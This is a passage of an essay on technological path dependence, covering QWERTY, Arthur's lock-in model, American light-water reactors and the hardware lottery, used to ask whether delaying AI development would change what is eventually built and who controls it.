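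Merton (1963) made a similar point about research grants in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Funders who want to avoid duplication may pay too few scientists to work on a problem, and its solution may then become "anything but inevitable" for a time. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that Mechanize would achieve little by abstaining alone, but poor evidence about an agreement among all the major developers, because the inventors on these lists hadn't agreed to hold back.

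Such an agreement may be impossible to reach or enforce. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Mechanize for ignoring the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. Another commenter doubts that this could happen in time, since it might take centuries while AI takes decades. The worry is reasonable, but a ten-year delay would only require a few governments to control a few companies and to trust, or be able to check, that the other governments were doing the same.

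### Who gets the telephone

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design on the same day. Barnett and colleagues consider this perhaps their most striking example, and it is good evidence that the telephone was about to arrive. But who would own it was still unsettled. Western Union held the rights to Gray's invention, and Potter recounts that its legal dispute with Bell's company cost millions of dollars before Bell's side won in 1879. Americans would have had telephones either way, but another company might have controlled them. The filing times don't show whether that would have been better or worse for customers.

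The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish leaves the same question open. The two societies had much in common in 1519, but two years later the Spanish had conquered the Aztec capital. Spanish ships and steel, local allies and smallpox mattered more to the people of Mexico than the fact that both societies had invented bureaucracy.

Nuclear weapons, too, might well have been built no matter which country abstained, since physicists in several countries knew by 1939 that a bomb might be possible. It still mattered that the United States built one before Nazi Germany could. The rules governing these weapons also mattered. No country has used one in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

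Some determinists think technology also shapes the answer to the question of control. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, argues that how a society produces things explains much of how it is governed. Rulers who live off natural resources, for example, have less reason to treat their people well than rulers who depend on their people's work. This makes Keller *more* worried about full automation, because governments would no longer need their citizens' labor.

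Keller nevertheless rejects the image of the stream, because not all water is at the bottom of the valley. Some sits in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for more than a million years. Keller's historical example is the end of British rule in America, Canada, Australia and India, which was bound to come in each. America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The countries differed in many other ways, so how they became independent can't explain everything that happened to them afterwards. But the deaths in India show that the route to an inevitable outcome can matter a great deal.

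Barnett's own forecasts leave much open. In an earlier article, which Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that human wages would crash below subsistence level at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. Barnett also warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. If wages fell that low, most people's lives would depend on who owned the machines and on whether governments taxed the owners and shared the money.

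In a reply to Kulveit, Barnett argued that a pause wouldn't meaningfully reduce the risk of AI systems seizing power by force, and that faster progress could save billions of lives. This is a better argument against delay than inevitability because it addresses how a pause would change the risk and what would be lost by waiting. But it needs evidence about what people would do with a pause, which the simultaneous invention of the telephone by two men doesn't provide.

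## The QWERTY keyboard and increasing returns

The typewriter, like the telephone, was going to arrive no matter who built the first good one. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), counts Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, as the fifty-second person to invent it. But its top row of letters was not certain to be QWERTYUIOP. David's account of how that layout came about became the standard example of path dependence in economics, and economists have argued about it ever since.

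### How QWERTY won

Sholes applied for a patent on his first typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the result. If a bar stuck near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter. Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters, starting from alphabetical order, to make the bars clash less often. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics made the last changes. They moved R to the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

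The QWERTY typewriter cost $125 and sold badly. At the start of the 1880s, Americans had little more than 5,000 of them, and rival designs were appearing. Some had no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, first came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, can be used to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

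David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was designed from the start around Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then favored QWERTY:

- The parts of the system were interrelated. A keyboard was worth little to an office without a typist who knew it, and a typist's training was worth little without offices that had the right keyboard.
- There were economies of scale. As more offices and typists used QWERTY, offices found trained staff more easily and typists found jobs more easily, so the next typist had more reason to learn it.
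- Investment was hard to undo. Typists couldn't cheaply unlearn a keyboard, and employers had little reason to retrain people who could take the new skill to another firm.

Manufacturers, by contrast, could change a machine's keys quite cheaply, so it paid them to adapt their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s, QWERTY was locked in.

On this account, the order of events mattered more than their dates. If touch typing had come ten years later, when machines that didn't jam were common, its inventors might have chosen the Ideal keyboard. But if those machines had also come ten years later, QWERTY would presumably have won anyway.

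David also thinks QWERTY was a mistake. In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a keyboard that was supposed to be much faster. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that typists retrained on it became so much more efficient that the training paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. David concludes that competition led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system".

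### Arthur's model of two technologies

David drew on W. Brian Arthur's work. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Customers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each must choose immediately and then keep what they chose. Half the customers, called type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. An observer knows everything except the order in which the customers will arrive, so to the observer each newcomer is equally likely to be either type.

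| Customer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| Type S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, and r and s are the amounts that each earlier adopter adds to a newcomer's payoff. With increasing returns, r and s are positive. Type R prefers A because aR is larger than bR, and type S prefers B because bS is larger than aS.

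The outcome depends on A's lead, d = nA − nB. A type S customer gives up B and buys A once the lead is large enough to outweigh the natural preference for B, which happens when

d > (bS − aS) / s.

Likewise, a type R customer gives up A once B is far enough ahead, which happens when

d < (bR − aR) / r.

While the lead is between these two limits, all buyers follow their natural preference, so the lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. Once the lead passes either limit, both types buy the leading technology, and the other never sells again. Mathematicians call such limits absorbing barriers.

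For example, suppose that each customer values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 5, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. A type S customer then switches to A when 2 × d is more than 5. Since the lead d is a whole number, this first happens when A is three adopters ahead, so the barriers are at −3 and +3.

From any point between the barriers, A's chance of winning is the average of its chances one step up and one step down. The chance therefore rises in equal steps, from 0 at −3 to 1 at +3:

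| A's lead | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |

If neither technology has a lead, each wins half the time. When one has a lead of d adoptions, lock-in takes an average of (3 − d) × (3 + d) further adoptions. From an even start, the outcome is settled after nine adoptions on average, though thousands more people may go on to buy the winner.

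If A starts one adopter ahead, B's chance of winning falls from one half to one third. A head start matters less when each adoption adds less to the payoff. With barriers at −30 and +30, lock-in takes 900 adoptions on average, and a one-adopter lead for A lowers B's chance only to about 48 percent.

Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In the model, customers then switch to whichever technology is behind, so the lead stays small and each technology ends up with half the market. Page's balancing urn behaves the same way. Arthur concludes that timing is "all-important" under increasing returns but matters little without them.

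### What a delay does in the model

Suppose a strike closes the factories of both A and B for a year before anyone has bought either. If the same customers then arrive in the same order, the same technology wins a year later, which is a pure delay. If the strike changes the order of arrival, the other technology may win, but each still has a chance of one half, so the delay is a redraw.

Now suppose the strike closes only B's factory. Customers whose old equipment wears out during the strike have to buy A. After one such sale B's chance of winning is one third, after two it is one sixth, and after three it is zero, even though B is as good as A and half of all customers prefer it.

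If a strike closes both factories after A has gone three ahead, the next customer still buys A whenever they reopen. Changing the outcome now takes a subsidy, and the subsidy needed grows with every sale. When A is three ahead, a type S customer would buy B with a subsidy of slightly more than 1. When A is ten ahead, the subsidy has to be more than 15 for type S and more than 25 for type R. Arthur therefore advises governments that have a clear favorite to support it at the outset.

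Even a delay to both technologies can change the odds if something else changes during it. If 60 percent of customers prefer A by the time the factories reopen, A's chance of winning rises to 77 percent, according to a formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. So a pause that delayed all AI developers equally might still favor one kind of AI, if customers or governments changed their minds during the pause. A pause in only one country would be more like the strike at B's factory.

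The period in which a small lead matters can be very short. Arthur suggests that gasoline cars gained their decisive edge over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better. Larger manufacturers then switched to gasoline, which increased its lead. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam-powered car could weigh about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. But nobody had spent 70 years improving steam cars, so it's hard to know how good they would have become.

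The model also leaves out the fact that typists retire and typewriters wear out, so a long delay could have a larger effect than it predicts. If typewriter sales and typing lessons had both stopped for 40 years, few QWERTY typists would have been left, and another keyboard would have had a new chance to become the standard.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Nobody can rerun the 1890s to see whether QWERTY would win again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts reran a small market for pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. After rating a song from one to five stars, participants could download it for free.

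The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the band and song names. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any later differences between the worlds came from chance and from people influencing one another.

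There were two experiments, each with its own eight worlds of about 700 people. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, next to their download counts. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more obvious.

In both experiments, all eight worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than the independent group. The hits also varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured this variation as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anybody, especially since a typical song had only about 20 downloads in each world. So the researchers also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves. The worlds differed from one another significantly more than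 the halves did, and the gap was larger in the second experiment.

Quality still limited how well or badly a song could do. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and on average, better songs did better in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads, because they could be either moderate successes or enormous hits.

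Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, found similar results with 2,930 mostly older participants. In another experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, they showed 12,207 people a chart that inverted the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although this didn't hold for the market as a whole. A false lead works like the head start in Arthur's model, because it changes the odds in a direction somebody chose.

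Other researchers' results are more mixed. According to a review in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), one experiment found that ranking the options adds more to unpredictability than social influence does. Another, in a supervised computer laboratory, found no evidence of social influence.

The listeners could enjoy a song just as easily if few other people had downloaded it, so nothing forced them to follow the crowd. There were much stronger reasons to conform in the keyboard market, so its outcome could plausibly have varied more across alternative histories. But the song experiments also suggest that a terrible keyboard would rarely have become the standard.

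### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's claim that the market had chosen badly. Their 1990 paper, *The Fable of the Keys*, finds virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak keyboard. The Navy study that impressed David had serious flaws, and Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee it (Interesting Thing of the Day, *The Dvorak keyboard layout*).

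In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and that they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. Strong then trained them further while a second group of equal ability had the same kind of speed training on QWERTY, and the Dvorak group did no better. Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong.

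Liebowitz and Margolis also cite three studies by ergonomists, which found that people typed 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster on Dvorak. Apple's advertisements in the 1980s had promised 20 to 40 percent. A typist who lost 100 hours to retraining and then typed 5 percent faster would need about 2,000 hours of typing to make up the lost time, which is roughly a year of full-time work rather than ten days. Beginners wouldn't need to retrain, so even a 5 percent gain might be worth having for them, but the loss from staying with QWERTY would still be small.

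*Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further in QWERTY's defense, arguing that national versions of the keyboard were highly efficient adaptations to local needs and technical problems.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis had a more general objection, which they set out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They think economists use one term for three different things:

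- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Somebody who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life, and be no worse off.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- In third-degree path dependence, people had or could have obtained the knowledge to choose better, and a better arrangement was feasible, but they didn't adopt it.

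Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. They use one of Arthur's own examples, in which the first customer gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice after thirty adoptions. If customers look only at the present payoff, they all buy A and never learn that B would have become better. But if they know there will be a hundred customers, they can all do better by choosing B. The owner of B could also sell at a loss to the first customers and recover the money from later ones.

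Arthur had ruled these solutions out to keep the model simple. Its customers can't wait, nobody owns the technologies, and future adoptions don't affect a customer's payoff. But foresight can also make matters worse. David points out that a system may win merely because buyers expect it to.

The contest between the videocassette formats VHS and Betamax supports Liebowitz and Margolis, because Betamax lost its early lead to a format with a longer recording time, which customers cared about. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, while Betamax could then record for two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months. VHS owed its longer recording time to a larger cassette. The formats were otherwise very similar, although many people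 believe that Betamax was better and that the market locked in VHS anyway.

### David's reply

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), David objects that path dependence is about how a process reaches an outcome. A path-dependent process may end in the best outcome, or in one of several equally good ones. Evidence that QWERTY is efficient therefore doesn't show that it was bound to become the standard.

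David also argues that the third degree is nearly empty by definition. It requires that everybody could be better off even *after* paying all the costs of switching, and sensible people wouldn't stay in such a situation for long. A bad early choice can do serious damage without meeting this test, because correcting it may cost too much. Before 2000, for example, companies and governments had to repair old software that couldn't handle the new date. David put the likely cost at $300 billion in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). The repairs were worth making, but better decisions in earlier decades could have avoided much of the expense.

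The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked David why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't profited by switching to a better keyboard. David replied that a single company chooses when nearly all typists already know QWERTY. Its choice doesn't show which keyboard would have been best for everyone to learn from the start. David thinks that once there is evidence of increasing returns, skeptics must prove that the market chose well, because economic theory no longer gives any reason to presume it did.

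David is right that there is no such presumption, but his original article said that the market chose badly, and there is no presumption of that either. The typing studies offer little support for his claim, and neither do experiments on markets. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in the laboratory for cases where people stayed with an inferior product and found none. The most reasonable reading is that a different sequence of events could have given us a different keyboard, probably about as good, so in the terms used for delays, the keyboard looks more like a redraw than a loss.

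David considers the keyboard a minor example that has had far too much attention, and suggests looking at more important cases, such as nuclear reactors and farming that relies on pesticides. AI hardware may be another such case.

### When waiting helps people choose

Liebowitz and Margolis don't count second-degree path dependence as inefficient, since people chose as well as they could with what they knew. But a delay can change what people know. David therefore advises governments to try to keep markets from settling irreversibly on one option before enough information is available, rather than to pick winners. The benefit of delay depends on how quickly people are learning, and it has to be weighed against what is lost by waiting.

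Suppose that one of two technologies will be worth 100 in the long run and the other 90, but nobody knows which is which. If people commit to one now, the expected value is 95. If they spend a year on trials that identify the better one 80 percent of the time, the expected value rises to 98, so the trials are worthwhile if waiting a year reduces the value by less than 3. But if the delay also stops the trials, people will know no more after the year than before it, and the expected value will still be 95. A pause in AI that also stopped safety testing would have the same defect.

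## The light-water reactor

Nuclear reactors are a more important case than keyboards. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched uranium. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that they dominate because the US Navy developed them early for its submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was too far ahead to catch, even though experts considered some of those designs better.

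American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s. When they tried again a generation later, reactors took longer to build and cost far more.

### Three kinds of reactor

When a uranium atom splits, it gives off heat, along with neutrons that can split more atoms. Most reactors contain a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split atoms more easily, and a coolant, which carries away the heat to make steam. The main designs of the 1950s used different moderators and coolants.

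| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Early fuel | Early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | Britain, France |

Ordinary water absorbs many neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split kind than natural uranium does. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms weigh about twice as much as usual, absorbs far fewer neutrons but is expensive to make. Graphite reactors are bulky, but the gas that cools them can get hotter than water, so they can turn more of their heat into electricity.

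The United States had already built huge enrichment plants for its nuclear weapons, so it had plenty of fuel for light-water reactors. Countries without such plants had good reason to prefer natural uranium.

### From submarines to power stations

Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, needed a compact and dependable reactor. The submarine *Nautilus*, which had a light-water reactor, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. A second submarine, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which reacts violently with water. The sodium system leaked, and the Navy soon replaced the reactor with a light-water one.

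Meanwhile, American officials worried that the Soviet Union would be first to offer other countries nuclear electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled American nuclear research, wanted a civilian power station quickly, and Rickover's team had the design closest to ready. The team and Westinghouse adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. Construction at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began in September 1954, and the reactor started up in December 1957. Nobody had shown that a design for warships, where space is short and cost matters less, would also be the best one for a power company.

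In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete light-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon made similar offers. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the two companies built 14 plants under these "turnkey" contracts and lost heavily on them. They stopped offering the contracts in 1966, but utilities ordered another 44 plants within the next year and a half, bearing the risk of cost overruns themselves.

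### How orders led to more orders

In Cowan's account, the early lead grew in four steps:

1. A utility chooses light water because the Navy and Shippingport have shown that it works.
2. Builders and operators learn from the new plant, so the next one should cost less.
3. The plant's record also reduces uncertainty. A company about to borrow a fortune may prefer a familiar design to one that could turn out better or could fail.
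4. Lower costs and lower risk bring more orders for light water, while its rivals get no orders and stay expensive and uncertain.

Suppose the cost of a plant falls by 10 percent each time the number built to the same design doubles. If the first light-water plant costs 100, the ninth costs about 72. Now suppose a rival design is always 10 percent cheaper at the same level of experience, so its first plant costs 90. A utility that needs one plant will pay 72 rather than 90. The rival would reach 72 by about its fifth plant, but no single utility has a reason to pay for the first four. Light water's lead therefore works like the head start in Arthur's model.

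American experience fits step three better than step two. By late 1969, when Oyster Creek began commercial operation, about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants. They had some reassurance from the Navy's record and the demonstration plants, but almost nobody knew what a full-size commercial plant cost. The turnkey prices misled the utilities because the manufacturers were selling at a loss.

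Costs then rose. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, compared 107 American plants and found that each doubling of total capacity multiplied the cost by about 2.15. At that rate, three doublings would make a plant about ten times as expensive. Industry guidelines typically assume that costs fall by 6 percent per doubling, which would make a plant 17 percent cheaper after three doublings. Since few savings appeared, American utilities seem to have kept ordering light-water reactors because they expected costs to fall with experience.

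### Did a better design lose?

Cowan had to rely partly on expert opinion, because nobody had developed the rival designs as thoroughly as light water. The case that light water was a reasonable choice rests on the several kinds of demonstration plant that the AEC helped build. An organic-cooled reactor at Piqua, Ohio, ran so late that the AEC ended its support for the design in 1963. The sodium-cooled graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, suffered equipment failures, and the AEC gave up on that design in 1964. At the Fermi plant near Detroit, a fast breeder reactor, which makes new fuel as it runs, had a partial meltdown in 1966. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in these trials.

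But the trials weren't an even contest, since the Navy had already paid to solve many of the light-water reactor's problems. The AEC also rushed some of the rival designs. It signed the Fermi contract a year after a meltdown in its first experimental breeder, although its safety advisers wanted more research. The Hallam plant differed considerably from the small reactor that had shown its design could work.

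Evidence from other reactor designs is mixed. Canada has run heavy-water reactors for decades. Britain chose its own advanced gas-cooled design in 1965, and seven years later the head of its state electricity company called the decision "an economic catastrophe we must not repeat". *Why British nuclear flopped*, which quotes the remark, attributes Britain's troubles only partly to the choice of reactor. A large helium-cooled reactor at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, ran badly and closed in 1989.

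Light water was therefore not clearly the wrong choice. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, it looks like second-degree path dependence at worst, since the buyers of 1963 couldn't have known that another design would do better. But they could have found out more by waiting. An experimental reactor with molten-salt fuel started at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1965, and a small helium-cooled plant began operating at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, in 1967. Both came too late to influence the first wave of orders.

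Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* discusses a book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who complained that engineers settled on a single technology too early and then made it bigger too fast. The evidence for the second complaint is firmer. In a statistical analysis by the US Energy Information Administration, doubling a reactor's size would have lowered its cost per kilowatt by about a third if construction had taken no longer. But doubling the size lengthened construction by about 66 percent, which was expensive. Together, the two estimates imply that doubling the size raised the cost per kilowatt by about 25 percent. Even if light water was the right design, utilities might have built better plants by waiting to see how the smaller ones performed.

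### The orders stop

Between 1963 and 1975, utilities ordered every American commercial reactor that was operating in 2016. They ordered nine more after 1975 and canceled all of them. Orders had stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted.

By 1975 utilities could see that plants were taking longer to build and costing more. Reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 cost over five times as much per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, as those begun in 1966 and 1967. Electricity demand had grown about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil embargo but averaged about 3 percent growth afterwards, so many plants on order were no longer needed. Regulators then responded to the accident at Three Mile Island by demanding changes even to half-built reactors.

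*Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, advised suppliers to prepare for three to five years without new orders, possibly followed by five or more years with very few. The wait was much longer, and the next reactors that utilities began building and completed were two at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, where major construction began in 2013.

By then, American companies lacked the necessary expertise and equipment, according to *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021). *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality* reports that the two Vogtle reactors took 11 years and cost $35 billion. The original estimate was $14 billion. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina abandoned two unfinished reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

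### Regulation, design changes or lost practice?

Some writers mainly blame regulation for the rising cost of nuclear construction. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* disputes the view that a lack of standard designs was the main problem. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that American policy caused the increase, since some other countries avoided one. ExchangeMonitor's *Growing cost of U.S. nuclear construction is triggered by policy decisions* (2026) reports that Pielke considers rule changes during construction the largest single cause. Rules can also add to costs without changing. A 2017 Idaho National Laboratory analysis, cited by C3 News Mag, attributed 41 percent of nuclear plants' spending on steel and reinforcing bars to quality-control and paperwork requirements.

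Eash-Gates and colleagues examined cost estimates for one standard Westinghouse design, broken down into 61 categories. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Later plants of the same standard design usually cost more than the first.

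"Indirect" is an accounting label, so the 72 percent figure doesn't settle the argument. An engineer's time counts as an indirect cost whether the engineer is correcting a mistake or redrawing pipes to satisfy a new rule. The database behind the estimates lists new regulations among the causes, along with constant design changes, rework and low morale. These causes also made one another worse. A new safety rule costs little if it arrives while a plant is still on paper, but it can mean tearing out finished work if the plant is half built. Because utilities had ordered so many reactors before anyone had much experience running them, many were half built when the rules changed.

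Lost practice can't explain why costs rose in the 1970s, when American companies were building more reactors than ever. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) reports that labor productivity fell during that boom as well as in recent projects. Many companies never got much practice. Of the 61 utilities that owned nuclear plants, 31 had only one reactor, and only about one in ten managed its own construction.

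Lack of practice is a better explanation for Vogtle. Labor productivity at recent American plants has been as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected. Finland and France also had long delays and overruns when they resumed building reactors after years without starting one. But all of these projects used new designs as well as inexperienced workers and suppliers, so it's hard to separate the two effects. It seems most plausible that regulation and unfinished designs did most of the damage in the 1970s, and that the long gap in construction then made recovery much harder.

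### Who builds reactors now

China took the opposite approach to American utilities. It first imported foreign reactors and made the simpler parts itself, then took on the harder parts. It later built about 30 reactors using just two domestic models. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. China's costs halved by the early 2000s and have since stayed roughly stable. The paper credits domestic suppliers, steady rules, cheap state finance and good construction management. China typically finishes a reactor in five or six years, about half the time France or the United States needs.

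China's reactors are relatively cheap, and nearly all of them use light water. The choice that Cowan criticizes therefore does not make high costs unavoidable, although another design might have been even cheaper.

By November 2026, 79 reactors were under construction worldwide, including 38 in China, 8 in India and 7 in Russia, according to BigGo Finance's *AI Power Demand Revives Nuclear* (2026). The IEA reports in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) that 94 percent of the reactors on which construction began over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. The United States still generates more nuclear electricity than any other country, mostly from old plants. But it added only Vogtle in a decade when China added 34 gigawatts, and analysts expect China to overtake it within ten years, according to Zaremba's *China Will Dominate Global Nuclear Energy Through 2035, Analyst Says*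 (2026).

China might have taken the lead in construction even if American companies had never stopped building, because its demand for electricity grew so quickly. The American slowdown probably affected the size of the gap more than whether China became a major builder. Loss of leadership in research is a separate question, since scientists can move between countries more easily than a steel forge can.

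Nuclear growth in China hasn't made up for the slowdown elsewhere. Nuclear power supplied 17.5 percent of the world's electricity in 1996 and 8.8 percent in 2025, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). Outside China, nuclear plants generated 14 percent less electricity in 2025 than in 2006.

### Waiting early and waiting late

If American utilities had built only a few full-size plants before about 1970, they would have had real construction costs to compare and several years of results from Peach Bottom and Oak Ridge. They might still have chosen light water, especially if the AEC had stopped paying for research on the alternatives. But they would have had more evidence for the choice, and fewer plants would have needed rebuilding when safety rules changed. Few companies had trained staff or specialized factories to lose by waiting.

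By the 1980s the nuclear industry had considerable expertise to lose. Welders retired and factories turned to other work, so a utility that ordered a reactor in 2010 couldn't start where the industry had left off in 1975. The gap also gave engineers time to design reactors that can cool themselves without pumps in an emergency, like those now used at Vogtle. It may also have reopened the choice of technology. In 2026 American regulators issued a construction permit nine months early for a reactor that stores heat in molten salt, as Loris (2026) told the Senate. The reactor, planned by TerraPower for Wyoming, is cooled by sodium, like the one the Navy removed from the *Seawolf*.

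## Chips, transformers and the design of later AI

The long gap in American reactor construction gave engineers time to work on other designs. A delay to AI might do the same, so that superintelligence built in 2040 would be a different kind of machine from one built in 2030. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use the transformer, and most run on graphics chips, or GPUs, originally developed for video games. If this combination is the best one, later developers will probably use it too. If it dominates because of an early lead, a delay could change what people build.

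### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at Google, raised this possibility in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the algorithms they needed, including backpropagation, which adjusts the connections in a network to reduce its errors. But training a network mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors were bad at this because they had to fetch the numbers from memory through a single narrow channel. GPUs can do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to classify pictures of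 cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s, AI students typically learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited programs based on logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks by about three decades, but they eventually prevailed. Hooker's best example therefore looks more like a delay than a permanent change of direction, which supports Barnett and colleagues. But it's easy to overlook ideas that never came back. One candidate is the capsule network, an image-recognition design intended to cope better with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Hooker doesn't claim they would have succeeded on other chips, and concedes that it's hard to know.

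Hooker also doubted that ever larger neural networks would lead to humanlike intelligence, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. That doubt looks much less convincing now. But the success of transformers doesn't show that they were the best choice, since no rival has received comparable investment.

### How the parts reinforce one another

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's attention layers compare each token with every earlier one to determine which are relevant. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one ten times as long needs about 50 million, a hundred times as many. But during training the comparisons don't have to be done one after another, so a GPU can do huge numbers of them together as matrix multiplications. Earlier recurrent networks had to process tokens in order, which made it harder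 to use GPUs fully.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model that trains efficiently on the available chips attracts more investment, larger experiments and better software tools, which make it even more convenient to use. Chipmakers then design for it. According to Hooker, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and was worth making only if its intended use lasted more than three years. Chipmakers therefore have to guess what AI developers will want five or six years ahead, and the safest guess is that they will want what they already use.

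People's training has a similar effect. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, points out that doctoral students spend years mastering existing methods and that reviewers trained in those methods are skeptical of radical alternatives. Funders also want evidence that a project is feasible, which is easier to supply for an established approach. Mabrok writes about science in general, but an engineer who has spent five years making transformers run faster on GPUs has the same reason to stick with them.

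The three conditions David used to explain QWERTY's persistence all seem to hold here. Chips, models and skills are worth more together, they improve as more people use them, and much of the investment in them is hard to undo.

### Is AI locked in to the transformer?

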